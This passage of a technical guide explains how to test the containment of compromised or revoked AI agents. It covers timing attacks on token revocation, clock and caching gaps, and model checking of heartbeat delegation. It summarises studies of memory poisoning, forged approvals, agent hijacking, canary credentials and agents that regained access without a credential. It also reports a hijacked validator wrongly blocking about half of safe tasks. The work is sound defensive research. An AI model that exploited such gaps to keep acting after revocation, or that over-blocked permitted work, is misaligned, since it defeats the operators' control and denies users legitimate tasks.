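The timing of the revocation also matters. With a five-minute token, the attacker keeps access for more than 290 seconds only if the revocation comes in the first 10 seconds of the token's life. If the tester runs twenty trials at random moments, there is about an even chance that all of them miss that period. The tester should instead order the revocation just after the issuer creates a token, the service refreshes its status list, or the planner signs a heartbeat.

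### Conditions that should make the test harder

A pass on a quiet afternoon doesn't show that the bound holds during an outage. The company should repeat the test under these conditions, which target weaknesses in the designs that the payments agent might use:

| Condition | How to create it | A design that passes | A design that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network cut | Block revocation messages but leave the agent's route to the payment service open | The service refuses payments 30 seconds after its last contact with the issuer | The service accepts the token for up to 300 seconds |
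| Wrong clock | Set the service's clock 30 seconds slow, then move it back an hour | Heartbeats work for at most 70 seconds, and the service stops when its clock jumps back | Old heartbeats work again for an hour |
| Deep delegation | Put two levels of helpers below the payments agent and stop the planner | Every agent loses access within 41 seconds | Each level adds about 41 seconds |
| Compromised middle agent | Stop the planner while the payments agent keeps signing heartbeats for its helper | The helper loses access within 41 seconds | The helper keeps paying until its token expires |
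| Caching verifier | Revoke just after the service has looked up the token | The service looks it up again before the next payment | The service accepts payments for the rest of its 30-second cache |
| Overload | Flood the system that distributes revocations | The service notices the delay and refuses payments | The service keeps relying on old information |

The tests of *Airlock*, which traces faulty data between agents and halts those that read it, show why overload belongs on the list. In the main tests, Airlock confirmed containment within 0.18 seconds of the alert in half of the runs. When the researchers spread 63 agents over 63 simulated sites, the central record fell 52 to 91 seconds behind. Only 1 of 22 runs then had no faulty actions after the alert. Airlock never wrongly declared an incident contained, but agents took the faulty actions while it was still waiting for records.

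An attacker can also combine conditions. A service that accepts a five-minute token throughout a network cut will accept it for 330 seconds if its clock is also 30 seconds behind. An automated test can cover all 15 pairs of the six conditions.

### Scripted attackers and live models

The procedure uses a script rather than a language model because it tests what the system allows in the worst case. A model may make mistakes, refuse, or stop early, and the design would then appear to have contained an attack that was never fully attempted.

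In Ghifiardi's *Optional Traps* (2026), groups of small language models attacked a mock service that held records. In one session they exported no records because all 90 of their export requests went to an address that didn't exist. Liu and colleagues saw a milder version of this when they repeated their experiment with a live agent running GPT-4.1 mini. The faulty gateways allowed all 344 calls that the agent made after the revocation, and 145 changed a file or database. In 4 of the 20 runs nothing changed, although the gateways were just as open as in the others.

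Other tests with live models measure whether an agent obeys an order to stop. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026), an agent carries out a health check on a server and is told to halt after its first or second command. The order appears either in the conversation or in the output of the agent's own command. The agent counts as complying if it issues no further commands. An agent that usually obeys is useful, because most stop orders go to agents that nobody has hijacked. But the result could change with a new model or an invoice worded to manipulate the agent, so a company can't use it to set *T*.

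Live models are still useful for finding routes that the script's author didn't think of, as OpenAI's agents did when they got back online without a credential. Testers can add each new route to the script. Live models also make detection tests more realistic. A script that sends 10 payments a second will trip almost any alarm, so detection looks faster than it would be against an attacker who sends one plausible payment a day. The company should time both kinds of attack.

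### What repeated trials support

Suppose the company runs the test 300 times and the system never exceeds its bound. If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the probability of seeing no failure is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The highest *p* that still leaves a 5% chance of this result is:

```
(1 − p)^300 = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099
```

The company can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. A quick approximation is to divide 3 by the number of trials:

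| Trials without a failure | Failure rate is probably below |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

For one of Ghifiardi's results, 0 successful attacks in 20 sessions, a slightly more cautious formula gives an upper limit of 16.1% on the attack success rate. Even 1% may be too high, because a company that revokes 1,000 agents a year could then have 10 failures.

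The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, but repeated runs of the same program often aren't. If nothing in the test varies, 300 identical runs provide about as much evidence as one. For this reason, Liu and colleagues didn't treat their 60 identical rounds as 60 random samples. The company can make its trials more informative by varying the timing, the load, the verifier and the delegation chain.

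The 1% figure is even less useful against an adversary, because it applies only to conditions sampled the way the tester sampled them. Suppose the payment service restarts once a day and accepts revoked tokens for 10 seconds while it reloads its records. A trial at a random moment has about a 1 in 8,640 chance of falling in that gap, so 300 such trials would all miss it 97% of the time. An attacker who can crash the service can cause the gap whenever they like, so the failure rate under attack is close to 100%, even though the company's estimate of less than 1% is still correct for random moments.

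### Model checking and proof

A model checker can find rare gaps of this kind because it examines every behaviour of a simplified system. The designer describes the states the system can be in, the steps that honest parties, attackers and failures can take, and an invariant, which is a condition that must hold in every state. The checker starts from the initial state and follows every possible step until it has visited every reachable state. If a state breaks the invariant, the checker prints the steps that led there, called a counterexample. TLA+ is a widely used language for these models.

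A small model of the heartbeat scheme could include the planner, the payments agent and its helper. Its state records whether the planner is running, how many intervals have passed since it stopped (0 to 5), the age of the newest heartbeat from each of the two parents (five values each), and whether the payment service has just accepted a payment. That makes at most 2 × 6 × 5 × 5 × 2 = 600 combinations. The invariant is that the service accepts no payment from the helper five intervals after the planner stopped. If the service checks only the nearest parent, the checker would find this counterexample:

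1. The planner and the payments agent both sign heartbeats.
2. The company stops the planner.
3. An attacker controls the payments agent, which signs a new heartbeat in each of the next five intervals.
4. The helper presents the newest one, and the payment service accepts its payment.

If the designer changed the rule so that the service checks every ancestor, the checker would no longer find a violation. However, each additional parent in the model multiplies the number of combinations by five, so ten more parents would give almost 6 billion. Designers therefore check small versions and hope that any flaw would appear in one. *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (2026) builds a separate model for each group of properties and limits its runs to 12 operations, so it would miss an attack that needs more.

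Ordinary tests can miss flaws that a model checker finds immediately. Airlock tested its protocol with one safeguard removed, and in 31 of 400 runs faulty actions got through after the system had declared containment. A test of only ten runs would miss that flaw about 45% of the time. Model checking also showed that removing either of two other safeguards allowed the same kind of failure.

A proof can cover systems of any size, which a model checker can't, but it holds only under its assumptions. Deochake proves the heartbeat bound only for a single parent and hasn't yet had a computer check the proof. Parakhin also left a model-checked version for future work. Proofs about agents usually assume that every action passes through the verifier and that attackers can't take over the issuer, but OpenAI's agents broke both assumptions.

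Deployed code can also differ from a correct model. A model may treat a revocation check and a payment as one step where the real program performs two, or a developer may forget to connect one tool. Researchers have several ways to narrow this gap:

- *AgentRFC* (2026) turns each counterexample from its TLA+ models into a test of real software. This can confirm that a flaw exists in practice, but a model that finds no flaw produces no test.
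- Khan ran the model of an outside gate and the actual program on the same random operations and found no difference between them.
- A company can record what its system does and check each record against the rules of the model, as the checker with 17 genuine records did.

None of these proves that the program matches the model, but they make an undiscovered difference less likely. A company should use them together with the timed tests.

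### A reviewer that fails and a policy that holds

A test can also check whether the system blocks a harmful action before anyone detects the compromise. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (Safin, Zisad and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four agents built in LangGraph. A supervisor, an ordinary program, passes each task to a researcher. A validator then approves or rejects the task, and an executor carries out approved tasks on a database of headers from 1,000 real emails. Gemma 4 31B ran the researcher and the validator. Of the 60 tasks, 36 were safe and 24 were tasks the executor should never carry out.

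The executor had two protections. It required a signed token tied to the task, which worked only once, and it looked up the action in a separate policy that no language model could influence. The researchers used two attacks:

| Attack | What happened | Unsafe tasks carried out without protections | Unsafe tasks carried out with both protections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory poisoning | A script replaced the validator and forged its approval | 100% | 0% |
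| Agent hijacking | The researcher read a document that claimed someone had already approved the task | 0% | 0% |

Each percentage covers three repetitions of the 24 unsafe tasks. The study reports that memory poisoning bypassed the validator's judgment in 100% of cases, but the script was written to produce that result and never called a model. The useful finding is that a completely compromised validator couldn't make the executor act outside the policy.

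The researchers then gave the attacker the key for signing tokens and tested each protection separately. The token check alone let every unsafe task through, while the policy check alone blocked them all. A signature shows only that someone with the key approved the action, and here that was the attacker. The comparison ran each task once.

In the main experiment, the policy check used the same labels that the researchers later used to score the results, so it couldn't have made a mistake. They repeated the test with a policy written without those labels, and again no unsafe task went through. However, the same group wrote the labels and the second policy, and the two agreed on all 60 tasks. A company's policy will probably contain errors, and the executor would carry out a harmful action that the policy allowed.

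Hijacking instead made the validator too strict. It never accepted the forged approval for an unsafe task, but it also blocked 49% of the safe tasks. The researchers added an observer, which used the same model to remove claims of prior approval before the validator read them. The share of safe tasks blocked then fell to 7%. The validator now approved about 4% of the unsafe tasks, perhaps because an obvious warning sign had been removed, but the policy check stopped them all.

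The estimate of 49% is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 28% to 70%. The forged approvals were conspicuous, so a subtler attack would probably get past the observer more often. The study supports a limit of *N* = 0 for actions outside a correct policy, from the first moment of a compromise. It provides no evidence about *T* because it involved no revocation and measured no times.

### What the published tests measured

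The published tests start their clocks at very different moments:

| Test | What ran | Start of the clock | Is detection included? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parakhin | Simulation with up to 10 agents | The revocation | No, although a simulated monitor triggers the revocation in one scenario |
| Deochake | Benchmarks, then live agents on GPT-4o-mini | The operator stops the parent | No |
| Khan | Scripts in six agent frameworks, then live models | The pause or stop command | No |
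| Liu and colleagues | Scripted calls on 16 machines, then a live agent | The revocation | No |
| *Airlock* | Scripted agents, then live agents on six model set-ups | An alert that the researchers trigger | Separately, for some faults |
| Ghifiardi | Live attackers in a laboratory | The service hands out a false credential | Yes |

The broker described earlier faced scripted agents, and its tests had no clock.

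Airlock's live test used real lamps in four rooms. The researchers corrupted a calendar entry, and the agent that read it adopted the error in every run with the fault. When Airlock was running, no wrong action followed the alert, and the typical time to confirmed containment was between 0.16 and 0.55 seconds. But the researchers had scheduled the alert themselves. In a separate experiment, Airlock's own detectors caught 35 of 36 faults within 0.65 seconds, but those faults broke explicit limits, such as an agent exceeding its permissions. Detectors of this kind wouldn't catch a payments agent that sends money to a false account while staying within its limits.

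Ghifiardi measured detection with a canary credential, a false key that no honest client should use. Any use of it raises an alert and revokes that client's access for 15 minutes. In one session, three of five attacking agents used the key and lost access 39, 54 and 59 seconds after the service had handed it out. The service refused their next 58 requests. The other two never used the key and went undetected. In an earlier test, a model ignored every decoy, found a real key that the service had leaked and exported the records in six calls.

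A test should therefore measure both detection time and the share of attacks that the company never detects. If that share is 40%, as in the session with five attackers, the median detection time is a poor guide to the worst case, and the company has to rely on credential expiry and spending limits for the undetected attacks.

The canary also caught an honest agent, which lost access because it used the leaked-looking key instead of the correct one in its instructions. A company that revokes access on any use of a canary will sometimes stop its own agents, which is a good reason to make these revocations temporary.

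In Ghifiardi's controlled comparison, attackers exported the records in 20 of 20 sessions when the service leaked its real key, in none of 20 after Ghifiardi removed the leak, and in none of 20 when a canary replaced the leaked key. The canary led to a revocation in 19 sessions, but this detection prevented no more exports than removing the leak did. All the attackers were small models, and a stronger one might have found another way in.

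### Evidence from real deployments

Containment time in real incidents includes delays that laboratory tests leave out. In OpenAI's case, deciding to act sometimes took the longest. OpenAI shut down the internal software service about a week after the June 27 alert on it, and CyberScoop reports that the company acted only after the service had failed.

In the break-in at Hugging Face, detection took longer. OpenAI's alert came eight days after the attack began. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* dates the first containment measures to July 20, a day after the alert. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, by the developer Simon Willison, OpenAI had already begun revoking credentials on July 19. The two dates may refer to different measures, but the one-day difference is far longer than any delivery time in the tests above. Reducing delivery from 40 seconds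 to 2 would have shortened the roughly nine days from the start of the attack to containment by less than 0.01%.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion on its side with a system that uses language models to sort security alerts and look for connections between them. It then used agents to reconstruct the attack from the log of the attackers' actions. A company can test a similar system by replaying a recorded attack and measuring the time until the first useful alert.

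A drill in the live system can also measure decision time, because the person on call has to decide whether an alert justifies stopping a working agent. The company should limit the drill to the test supplier, set a small spending cap and give one person the power to end it. The drill should include an ambiguous alert, since people respond faster to an obvious attack than to one that might be an ordinary fault. The company should repeat the drill after any change to the verifiers, because one new copy of the payment service with a default cache setting can invalidate the earlier result.
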